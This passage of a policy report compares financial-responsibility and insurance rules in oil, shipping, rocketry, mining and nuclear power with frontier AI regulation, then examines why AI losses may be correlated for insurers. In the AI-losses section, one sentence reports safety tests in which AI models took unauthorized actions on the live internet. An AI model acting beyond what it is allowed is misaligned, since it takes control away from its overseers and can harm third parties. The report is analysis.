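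A surety company or a bank expects the firm to repay it, so it studies the firm's accounts and may demand collateral, much as a lender would. An insurer normally absorbs the loss, but it may refuse to pay if the firm broke the terms of the policy. Some rules remove this defense. For example, an American trucking company's policy must include an endorsement that requires the insurer to pay injured members of the public even if the policy would not otherwise have covered the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the trucking company.

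### Tankers and offshore platforms

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Under the Act, most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American waters, and the Coast Guard can detain a ship that lacks one.

The amount a shipowner must prove it can pay for an oil spill depends mainly on the ship's type and size. By law, the Coast Guard must raise the underlying liability limits with inflation. *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits*, a rule it issued in 2022, raised the limit for a large double-hulled tanker to about $2,500 per gross ton, or roughly $400 million for a supertanker of 160,000 gross tons. If a spill costs more than the limit, a federal trust fund, built up largely through a tax on oil, can pay the excess up to a ceiling. Owners lose the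 protection of the limit if they were grossly negligent or broke certain safety rules.

Shipowners get most of their liability cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. A dozen clubs insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share large claims and buy reinsurance together, which lets them offer up to $1 billion of cover for an oil spill.

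The clubs nevertheless refused to provide the guarantees that the 1990 Act called for, because claimants can sue a guarantor directly and the guarantor gives up most of an insurer's defenses. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop coming to American ports. Specialist companies then started selling the guarantees, relying on the clubs' ordinary policies to reimburse them.

Private businesses enforce ship insurance too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that a tanker needs this insurance to dock at nearly all of the world's major oil terminals. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Tankers could no longer unload Iranian oil, so they stopped loading it, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

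Under a separate rule, operators of offshore platforms must show they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the volume of their worst-case spill. The $150 million maximum applies to any worst case above 105,000 barrels.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. A federal court later found that about 3.2 million barrels of oil had entered the water. The amount a firm must prove it can pay rises with the size of a possible spill, but only up to about a thirtieth of that volume.

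BP has put its total costs from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at about $65 billion, more than 400 times the $150 million maximum that regulators can require an offshore operator to prove it can pay under the Oil Pollution Act. The Act also limited an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damages to $75 million, apart from cleanup costs, but BP said it would not rely on the limit. Within two months of the spill, it had agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims.

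The victims got paid because BP, which had caused the spill, could afford to pay them. It had earned about $17 billion the year before. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets, and spread its largest settlement with the government over up to 18 years, all of which was possible because people kept buying its oil. A small company drilling the same well would have had to prove it could pay the same $150 million, and victims could have collected little beyond that and whatever the company, its partners, and the federal trust fund could pay.

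The government has since raised the liability limit for offshore damages to about $168 million. The most an operator can be required to show it can pay is still $150 million, because Congress set that figure in the Act and has not changed it. An operator can therefore comply without showing that it could pay damages up to the limit, let alone the cost of cleanup.

### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, calculates the required cover separately for each operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* gives the legal standard as the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss from injury or property damage that the launch could reasonably be expected to cause.

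The FAA simulates a launch going wrong in tens of thousands of ways and estimates how likely each level of loss is. It disregards losses to the public with a probability below one in 10 million, and it values each casualty at $3 million. The resulting loss estimate is often around $100 million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory committee drawn largely from the industry. That would compensate about 33 casualties if there were no property damage.

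The operator must obtain this cover, or show that it can pay in some other way, as a condition of its license. The FAA bases the required amount on an estimate of harm. The current rule, eCFR's *Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities*, caps this amount at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. If insurers worldwide will not sell that much at a reasonable cost, the cap drops to the amount they will sell.

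The federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today, for losses above the insured amount. This backstop is less certain than the insurance because the government pays only if Congress provides the money, according to the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. It is also temporary, though SpaceNews reports that Congress has extended it through September 2028. The launch company is liable again for losses above the government's share.

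Everyone involved in a launch must also give up the right to sue the others, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page. A customer who loses a satellite cannot sue the launch company for it, which leaves more of the insurance for outsiders.

The advisory committee wanted the FAA to ignore any loss less likely than one in a million, which would lower the required insurance. It argued that expecting $300 million to $400 million across the industry would be "unreasonable and most likely unachievable". Its members have an interest in cheaper insurance. But Congress created the system partly to encourage commercial spaceflight, and the committee credits the system with helping new companies enter the market.

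SpaceX must show the FAA that it has this cover before it launches a rocket, but no American law requires anything similar before its AI business releases a model.

### Waste sites and trucks

Owners of hazardous waste sites must show they can pay for eventually closing the site safely and for harm from accidents. They must estimate the closure cost and adjust it for inflation every year. For sudden accidents, such as explosions, the required amounts are $1 million per accident and $2 million a year. For gradual ones, such as a landfill leaking into groundwater, they are $3 million and $6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency set these accident amounts in the early 1980s and has not raised them since.

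The owner can use any of the six instruments. To pass the financial test for accidents, a company normally needs a tangible net worth of at least $10 million and at least six times the amount it has to cover. Tangible net worth is its physical and financial assets minus all its debts, not counting goodwill or patents. The company must also have enough working capital or an investment-grade credit rating.

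A firm that relies on a financial test to prove it can pay must pass the test again every year. If it fails, it has to find another form of cover at a time when insurers and surety companies have good reason to refuse it.

Trucking companies that carry ordinary freight between states for hire need $750,000 of cover, while those carrying the most dangerous cargoes need $5 million. The lower amount took full effect in 1985 and would be about $2.3 million if it had kept up with consumer prices. Regulators considered an increase in 2014 but dropped the idea in 2017. A crash that leaves one person needing lifelong care can easily cost more than $750,000, so the victims of a small trucking company may recover only part of their losses.

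### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* calls this kind of deal a "grand bargain", in which a company may use land in profitable but damaging ways now in exchange for an expensive cleanup later. Companies normally post a bond to back up that promise. Some states let financially strong companies "self-bond" instead, which means they pass a financial test and promise to pay.

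Three of the largest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Peabody had qualified for self-bonding in Wyoming using the accounts of a subsidiary, whose finances looked stronger than those of its heavily indebted parent.

Wyoming could have demanded surety bonds, but the companies could not easily have bought them, and closing the mines would have left the state with the cleanup. It settled for priority claims in the bankruptcies, getting up to $61 million for Alpha's $411 million of obligations and up to $75 million for Arch's $486 million, or about 15 percent in each case. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds when they left bankruptcy, so Wyoming was not left with their cleanup. But the state had been relying on the companies' own money, and all three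 ran out of it after the same fall in coal prices.

Surety bonds have run into a similar problem in coal mining, where strong insurers have left the market as the industry has declined, according to *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026). Indemnity National took their place. Its gross premiums grew from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023, and it now backs about 70 percent of West Virginia's coal reclamation bonds, worth $620 million. Of the 472 mines it bonded as of 2022, only 49 produced more than trivial amounts of coal.

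ERP Environmental Fund, a mining company bonded by Indemnity National, laid off its workers in 2020. The state chose not to call in the bonds because it concluded that doing so would probably make Indemnity National insolvent. Macey and colleagues describe mining companies like ERP as "too liable to regulate", because regulators stop enforcing the law against them for fear of having to take over the cleanup. An outside payer is therefore useful only if it can stay solvent when many of its customers fail at the same time.

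### What bonding did in Texas

The best evidence that financial responsibility rules change behavior comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Once a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to plug the "orphan" well. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies what happened when Texas began requiring every producer to have a bond.

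Texas had introduced bonds in 1991, but producers with a clean record could pay a fee of $100 a year instead, and most did. A 2001 law phased out the alternatives to bonds, though producers could still use a letter of credit or a cash deposit, according to the House Research Organization. A Texas Legislature bill analysis shows that the law raised one fee from 3 percent of the bond's value to 12.5 percent, then abolished that option in 2004.

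The new rule applied to each producer at its first annual license renewal from March 2002 onward. The state assigns the renewal months, and producers cannot change them. So in September 2002, a producer with an April renewal already had a bond, while an otherwise similar one with a December renewal did not. Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month, at the same oil price. To measure how many producers quit, he compared those due for renewal shortly before March 2002 with those due shortly after.

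A producer had to post either a bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, an earlier version of the research, reports that a surety company typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value a year. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay more than 10 to 15 percent and might have to put up collateral. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2 percent and $3,750 at 15 percent, the latter being about a seventh of the annual revenue of a producer at the 20th percentile by size.

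Around 10 percent of producers quit in a normal year. The rule added 5 to 7 percentage points, and almost all of the increase came from small producers. Among long-established producers in the smallest fifth, the share leaving rose from 16.5 percent in the year before the rule to 28.3 percent in the year it took effect, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. In the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0 to 7.1 percent.

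The producers that quit had about 42 percent more environmental violations per well than those that stayed. They were also more than twice as likely to face plugging costs of more than double their annual revenue. Other companies took over about 88 percent of their leases, so most of their wells stayed open.

Among the smallest 80 percent of producers, those that stayed in business cut production by about 5 percent once they had a bond. In neighboring years, the same comparison shows no measurable drop at renewal. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, though some high-cost production ended.

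**Environmental harm.** Departing producers left 65 percent fewer orphan wells per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25 percent. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active rigs, and by 51 percent when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison.

The findings on harm are less secure than those on which producers left, because they rest mainly on comparing the years before and after the change. Boomhower counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, reasoning that producers cleaned up their records early to get cheaper bonds. Another change at about that time could have caused the drop, but he found no other new Texas rule that would explain it. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) also reports that violations fell among small producers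 and hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if the bonds were responsible.

A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a $25,000 bond would pay for almost none of it. The rule seems to have worked mainly because each producer had to persuade a surety company to back it, at a price that depended on the producer's record and finances. A financial responsibility rule can therefore make an industry safer without providing nearly enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

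### Leaking fuel tanks

Gas stations provide similar evidence. Federal law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak, usually $500,000 or $1 million per incident. Many states set up public funds that met this requirement for owners, typically charging them all about the same regardless of their tanks' age. Boomhower describes a study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther that found fewer leaks in seven states after those states made owners buy private insurance. He cautions that the study used statewide totals, so it cannot show how individual companies responded.

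In a separate study, Yin, Kunreuther and White looked at individual gas stations. Michigan closed its public fund to new claims in 1995, so owners had to turn to private insurers. The insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to replace old tanks before they failed. Costly leaks fell more than 20 percent below what they would otherwise have been, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

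Insurers in both Michigan and Texas could see what made a customer risky, because a tank's age and material are easy to check and an oil producer's violations are on file with the state.

### Selling the liability

Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, reports that the bill for plugging and cleaning up Texas's orphan wells has reached a record $202 million. Small bonds help to explain the bill. A $25,000 blanket bond spread over 10 wells provides $2,500 a well, while plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds in 11 of the 13 states studied were too small to pay for plugging the average orphan well.

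A small bond also gives owners a reason to sell old wells to companies that will never plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold, often to smaller companies. A small company with lower costs may keep a well producing for longer. But non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

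The company Diversified Energy owned about 68,000 wells when Macey and colleagues collected their data, including many bought from Chevron and the gas producer EQT. Plugging them all would cost an estimated $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, more than three times the company's 2023 revenue of $1.05 billion. The sellers could have afforded the work but are no longer formally responsible for it.

Macey and colleagues conclude that the only reliable method is "full-cost bonding", in which a company sets aside enough liquid assets at the start to pay for the whole cleanup. This is feasible for a well or a mine because the cleanup is certain to be needed and engineers can estimate its price. It would be much harder for accidents that may never happen and have no obvious maximum cost. The nuclear industry handles such accidents by making reactor operators contribute to one another's losses.

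### How frontier thresholds compare

The next table sets the main rules beside SB 53.

| Rule | Proof required | What sets the amount | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | About $2,500 per gross ton for large double-hulled ships | Type and size of ship | Regular inflation increases |
| Offshore platforms | $35 million to $150 million | Worst-case spill | Maximum fixed since 1990 |
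| Rocket launches | Up to $500 million for claims by the public | Simulated losses | New calculation for each license |
| Hazardous waste sites | Closure costs, plus $1 million to $3 million per accident | Cost estimate; type of accident | Closure costs yearly; accident amounts fixed since the 1980s |
| Trucks | $750,000 to $5 million | Type of cargo | Fixed since the 1980s |
| Texas oil and gas wells | $2 a foot, or a blanket bond | Depth or number of wells | No automatic increases |
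| SB 53 | None | Not applicable | Yearly review of which developers count as large |

In every row but the last, the amount depends at least roughly on the harm the activity could do. A bigger ship carries more oil, and a deeper well costs more to plug. SB 53's revenue figure determines which duties a developer has, but it doesn't set an amount of money for victims.

The older rules also apply before the dangerous activity starts. New York's RAISE Act comes closest to this among the frontier AI laws, but the advance statement it requires covers who owns the developer, not whether it can pay.

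In these industries, unless a company passes a financial test, another party is responsible for paying if the company fails. That party has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to check how the company behaves. A developer above the frontier threshold has no such party unless it chooses to buy insurance.

The older industries' rules are weakest on periodic review. Tanker limits rise with inflation because the law requires it, but the amounts that truck and offshore platform operators must prove they can pay have lost more than half their value. California will at least review its AI thresholds every year, but those thresholds determine which developers must publish safety plans, not how much they must be able to pay.

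The financial test is the instrument most like a revenue threshold, because both rely on a company's accounts. The hazardous waste version is far stricter than SB 53's revenue threshold, which requires no net worth. Under the hazardous waste test, a developer would need a tangible net worth of at least $6 billion to show that it could cover $1 billion of damage itself.

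## How does nuclear power cover accidents no operator could pay for?

Owners of large nuclear reactors in the United States must help pay for a serious accident at any of the others. Their contributions and the damaged plant's insurance could provide about $16.3 billion for victims. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress decides what else victims receive.

Congress created this system with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a severe accident could cost far more than any insurance they could buy. Insurers offered $60 million of cover, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry. The Act promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. In 1975, Congress started to replace the government's promise with contributions from reactor owners.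 By late 1982, when the 80th large reactor got its license, those contributions and the insurance could cover the full $560 million.

### Who pays, step by step

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current rules:

1. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most legal defenses. Victims then have to prove their injury, its cost, and that the radiation caused it, but not that anyone was careless.
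2. The owner's insurer pays the first $500 million. This is the most liability insurance an owner can buy for one site, and the law requires every owner of a large reactor to buy it.
3. The owners of all 95 participating reactors split the next part of the loss equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million.
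4. Liability ends there. Congress has committed itself to considering further compensation, but the Act names no source for the money.

The table applies these rules to two accidents.

| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer of the damaged site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) |
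| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $0 | $83.7 billion |

Victims of the smaller accident would eventually be paid in full. But an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting $9.5 billion would take just over four years. Victims of the larger accident would share about $2.8 billion in the first year. After more than six years, they would have received 16 cents on the dollar, plus whatever Congress added.

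The company that had the accident pays the same premium per reactor as every other owner. If it owns a single reactor, it contributes 1 percent of the $10 billion. It also loses the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but its liability to the public adds little to that incentive.

No fund is set aside before an accident, so victims depend on the owners' ability to pay afterwards. The yearly limit on payments makes it more likely that owners can pay. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), studied the 2018 accounts of selected owners and concluded that they could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor a year. Insurers had agreed to pay if some owners defaulted, but only up to $30 million for one accident, little more than a single reactor's payment for a year.

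The scheme exempts reactors under 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums and requires them to carry at most $74 million of insurance, with the federal government covering further damage up to a total of $560 million. NuScale, a small-reactor developer, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. The whole plant could produce 462 megawatts but would owe no retrospective premiums, because the law measures each reactor separately. A compute threshold could similarly miss a developer that trained several models, each with just under 10^26 operations.

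### Why the insurers formed a pool

In the 1950s, nuclear insurers had only a few planned reactors to cover and no serious commercial accidents to help them set prices, as car insurers have with past crashes. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, in which each member takes a fixed share of every policy. In 2019, it had 23 members, which kept 66 percent of the risk and passed the rest to other insurers. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so a member can commit a large sum to the pool without also facing claims from homeowners it insures after the same accident.

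The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about 0.2 percent of the policy limit. Owners pay more for large reactors and for those near cities. They can get up to 75 percent of their premiums back, depending on the whole industry's losses.

The pool's engineers inspect the plants, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with assessments by the NRC and the industry's own safety body, which suggests the inspectors detect real differences between plants.

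The insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study used their premiums to infer that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. When the NRC looked in 1992 at actual events, the insurers' estimate turned out to be closer. This may be partly luck, since insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk.

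Despite decades of experience, insurers offered less coverage in 2019 than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation. They offered $60 million in 1957, worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million in 2019. Nearly all the growth in the money available to victims has come from reactor owners' promises to help pay for each other's accidents.

### Why operators watch each other

An owner that may have to pay $158 million per reactor for someone else's accident has a reason to care how other companies run their plants. But this incentive doesn't seem to have been enough on its own. Congress introduced the retrospective premiums in 1975, and the owners didn't set up a body to inspect each other until December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

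By then operators were more worried that another accident could close the whole nuclear industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that this could have happened because the country had other ways to make electricity. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the chief executive of Detroit Edison told his counterparts.

The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends teams to examine each plant's equipment, staff and management. It had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010. Once a year, its president showed the companies' chief executives how each of them had scored, a method one executive called "management by embarrassment". INPO originally sent its written reports to the whole industry, and the people writing them avoided blunt criticism. It later sent them only to the plant's owner, which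 made the discussions franker.

INPO can't legally shut down a plant, but it can put a lot of pressure on an owner. When managers at Philadelphia Electric kept failing to fix problems at the Peach Bottom plant, INPO set up an industry panel to review the case. The panel harshly criticized Philadelphia Electric's leaders, and the company's board pushed them into early retirement.

Insurance gives INPO more power. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required owners to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion of cleanup costs. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, sells them this insurance. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). A company that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to keep operating.

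### Did plants become safer?

American plants became more reliable. They produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent of it in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less common after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO's index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

It's hard to know how much of this is due to insurance or INPO. Taylor and Wolak note that the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, that a few large companies took over many of the plants, and that new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. High output can even conflict with safety. In the summer of 2011, wholesale electricity in Texas sold for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's operating costs were around $15. An owner would have lost a lot of money by shutting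 down for a safety check.

Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, finds a relationship between insurance premiums and measures of nuclear safety. Premiums may encourage owners to be careful, or insurers may just charge less for plants that are already safe. All large American reactors are in the same insurance scheme, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group outside it, as Boomhower could when comparing Texas oil producers with and without bonds.

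### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effects on anyone's health, and the $140 million available from the first layer of insurance easily covered the claims. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, which some did. They also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a lawsuit over residents' economic losses. In total, insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

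Cleaning up the plant cost far more, about $973 million. No American accident has triggered the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how reliably owners would pay them.

Japan's law made nuclear operators liable without limit but required them to arrange only about $1.1 billion of private cover. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service puts the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a total of over $200 billion, which appears to include the cleanup.

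The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay. The Japanese government created a new body to supply the company with money for victims, which the company and Japan's other nuclear operators are to repay over many years. The state also took a controlling stake in the company in 2012. Unlimited liability gave victims a claim to full compensation, but the company needed government money to pay it. The operators' repayments are somewhat like retrospective premiums, but Japan arranged them only after the accident.

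The American scheme would also have struggled to cover Fukushima's damage. If each of the three reactors counted as a separate accident, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, roughly half of the lower damage estimate. Owners could then owe three sets of premiums, or about $74 million per reactor a year, well above the $50 million at which Arceneaux and colleagues expected some to have trouble paying. Owners might also have less income to pay with if their reactors were shut down, as every reactor in Japan was within 14 months of the Fukushima accident.

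### How much is the cap worth?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for insurance against damage above it. Supporters reply that victims get money more reliably, and possibly faster, than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at roughly $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Horst argues in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* that both the definition and the size of the subsidy need correcting.

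The expected loss above the cap depends heavily on how likely a terrible accident is. Plant owners' studies estimate that the worst accident would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant, depending on the site. Suppose that one in ten cases of core damage leads to a $57 billion accident, about $41 billion above the cap. If core damage happens once in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected loss above the cap is about $200,000 per reactor a year. At the insurers' old estimate of once in 400 reactor-years, the expected loss is about $10 million.

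These figures also overstate what the cap costs victims. Without it, an owner would be liable for the full $57 billion but might have only a few billion dollars to pay. Victims may well collect more from the industry under the cap than from one bankrupt company without it.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Nuclear power and frontier AI both have few operators. Taylor and Wolak counted 25 companies running American reactors, and only about five to eight AI developers have full duties under SB 53. A small group can more easily agree on rules and monitor its members. That is one attraction of Trout's proposal for limited, exclusive liability on the nuclear model, and of proposals to make developers cover one another's unpaid damages. But each member also has to pay more. Raising $15.8 billion takes $166 million from each of 95 reactors, or $3.2 billion from each of five developers.

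Reactors are also licensed and stay in one place, so the NRC can stop an uninsured plant from operating, and inspectors can return to the same equipment for decades. American AI developers don't need a license to train or release a model. They replace their models so often that an inspection may soon be out of date, and they can't recall a model once they have published its weights.

It is usually clear whose reactor leaked, so it is practical to put all the liability on one company. Liability for harm involving AI may be harder to assign to one developer, because an attacker might use models from several developers or a published model that someone else has modified.

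Engineers can estimate the damage from a reactor's worst accident using its design, the weather, and the number of people living nearby. The estimate can be badly wrong, but it gives lawmakers a figure to compare with the liability cap. Frontier models have no comparable figure, since the damage depends partly on what users try to do with them.

Finally, the scheme needs most of its members to remain able to pay when one has an accident. American reactors are spread across the country and rarely fail together, and after Three Mile Island most of them kept selling electricity. AI developers' models may share weaknesses, especially if they are trained in similar ways or on each other's outputs. Even if only one model failed, customers might stop trusting the others, and the surviving developers would owe billions of dollars while their revenue was falling.

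## How much cover will insurers sell against AI losses that strike together?

Insurers have sold frontier AI developers very little cover compared with the harm their models might do. The largest reported amount is OpenAI's $300 million, and one person familiar with the policy says the real figure is much lower. Insurers as a group have plenty of money. US property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as home damage, car accidents and business liability, have about $1.3 trillion more in assets than they owe. But insurers are reluctant to commit much of their money to AI, partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

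Capacity is the total cover insurers are willing and able to sell against a risk. Correlated losses, which tend to hit many policyholders at once from a single cause, use up capacity much faster than unrelated ones.

### The arithmetic of correlated losses

An insurer needs enough money to pay its claims in almost any year, and European rules set the standard at all but one year in 200. This takes less money than paying every policy in full, because most customers won't make a claim in the same year.

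Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies with a limit of $100 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance per year of claiming the full amount. On average, the insurer pays one claim a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will be four or fewer in about 99.7 percent of years, so $400 million is enough to meet the standard.

Now suppose all 100 customers rely on the same AI model, which fails either for all of them or for none. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $10 billion. Its average payout is still $100 million a year, but it needs the whole $10 billion to meet the standard.

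Investors who put up that money expect a return. If they want 10 percent a year and the insurer has no other costs, its premiums must cover average claims plus 10 percent of the extra money it holds.

| | Independent claims | All claims together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for 99.5% of years | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Total premium per year | $130 million | $1.09 billion |
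| Premium per policy | $1.3 million | $10.9 million |

Few companies would pay $10.9 million a year to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million. An insurer with only $400 million could instead sell fewer policies. It could safely sell 100 if the claims were independent, but only four if they all came at once.

Real AI losses will fall in between, and an insurer can meet a solvency standard yet still be unable to pay them. Suppose a shared flaw accounts for a tenth of each customer's risk, so that all 100 fail together about once in 1,000 years. The insurer still meets the 99.5 percent standard with $400 million, because the standard doesn't require it to hold money for events that rare. If all 100 do fail together, customers will collect 4 percent of what they are owed.

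Insurers can pass on part of their risk by buying insurance themselves, which is called reinsurance. This works well for hurricanes. A reinsurer can use the same money to back hurricane cover in Florida and earthquake cover in Japan, because the two disasters are very unlikely to happen together. Reinsurance works less well for AI losses if companies in Florida and Japan use the same model, because one fault in it could cause losses in both places at once.

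A large insurer would still need less than $10 billion of new money for the 100 policies, because some of the money behind its hurricane policies could also back its AI policies. The table's last column is therefore a worst case. But a serious AI accident could also lead to claims on the insurer's cyber, property and liability policies, and lower the price of the shares it owns.

### Why AI failures may coincide

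Thousands of unrelated businesses use the same few models for hiring, lending, health care and customer service. CSIS gives the example of a model that consistently makes the same error in medical diagnosis, which could lead to claims against every company that relies on the model. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a slightly miscalibrated AI system that inspects products on an assembly line. It passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

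AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are another source of correlated losses. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if the model tends to misbehave in a certain situation, many of the copies may do so. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. The rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower, but even a rare fault can cause many losses when enough copies are running.

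Attackers can also use AI to hit many companies at once, including companies that don't use AI. Ransomware gangs used to need a skilled team for each attack, which limited how many victims were worth attacking. The typical time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS. If many firms use the same software, AI can turn one flaw into "a portfolio-level event", as a specialist told Insurance Times.

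Insurers can look up how many houses they cover on a stretch of coast, but they usually can't tell how many of their customers depend on a particular AI model. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, insurers said they collect little data on customers' use of AI and often don't know whether a customer uses it at all.

Many AI losses are unrelated, however. For example, Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives. Shared failures can also be limited, because businesses set up the same model in different ways and a developer that hosts its own model can fix a fault for everyone within hours. Insurers could probably cover a lot of everyday AI risk on ordinary terms if they could separate it from the risk of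 a shared failure.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have dealt with correlated losses for years. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate.

The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from a global cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Property insurers had therefore sold cover for such an attack without meaning to or charging for it, a problem the industry calls "silent cyber".

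Insurers responded by writing clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required dedicated cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Companies can still buy cover for smaller state-backed attacks, but if a government used an AI model in a cyberattack that caused a national catastrophe, the victims' cyber insurance probably wouldn't pay.

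In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would pay for only 10 to 20 percent of it. Insurers got through the event easily because many policies had low limits or didn't cover the first several hours of an outage, which left customers with most of the cost.

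CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That seems to overstate the difference, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each hit many companies at once. Cyber insurance grew to several billion dollars a year in American premiums despite that risk, and AI insurance might do the same.

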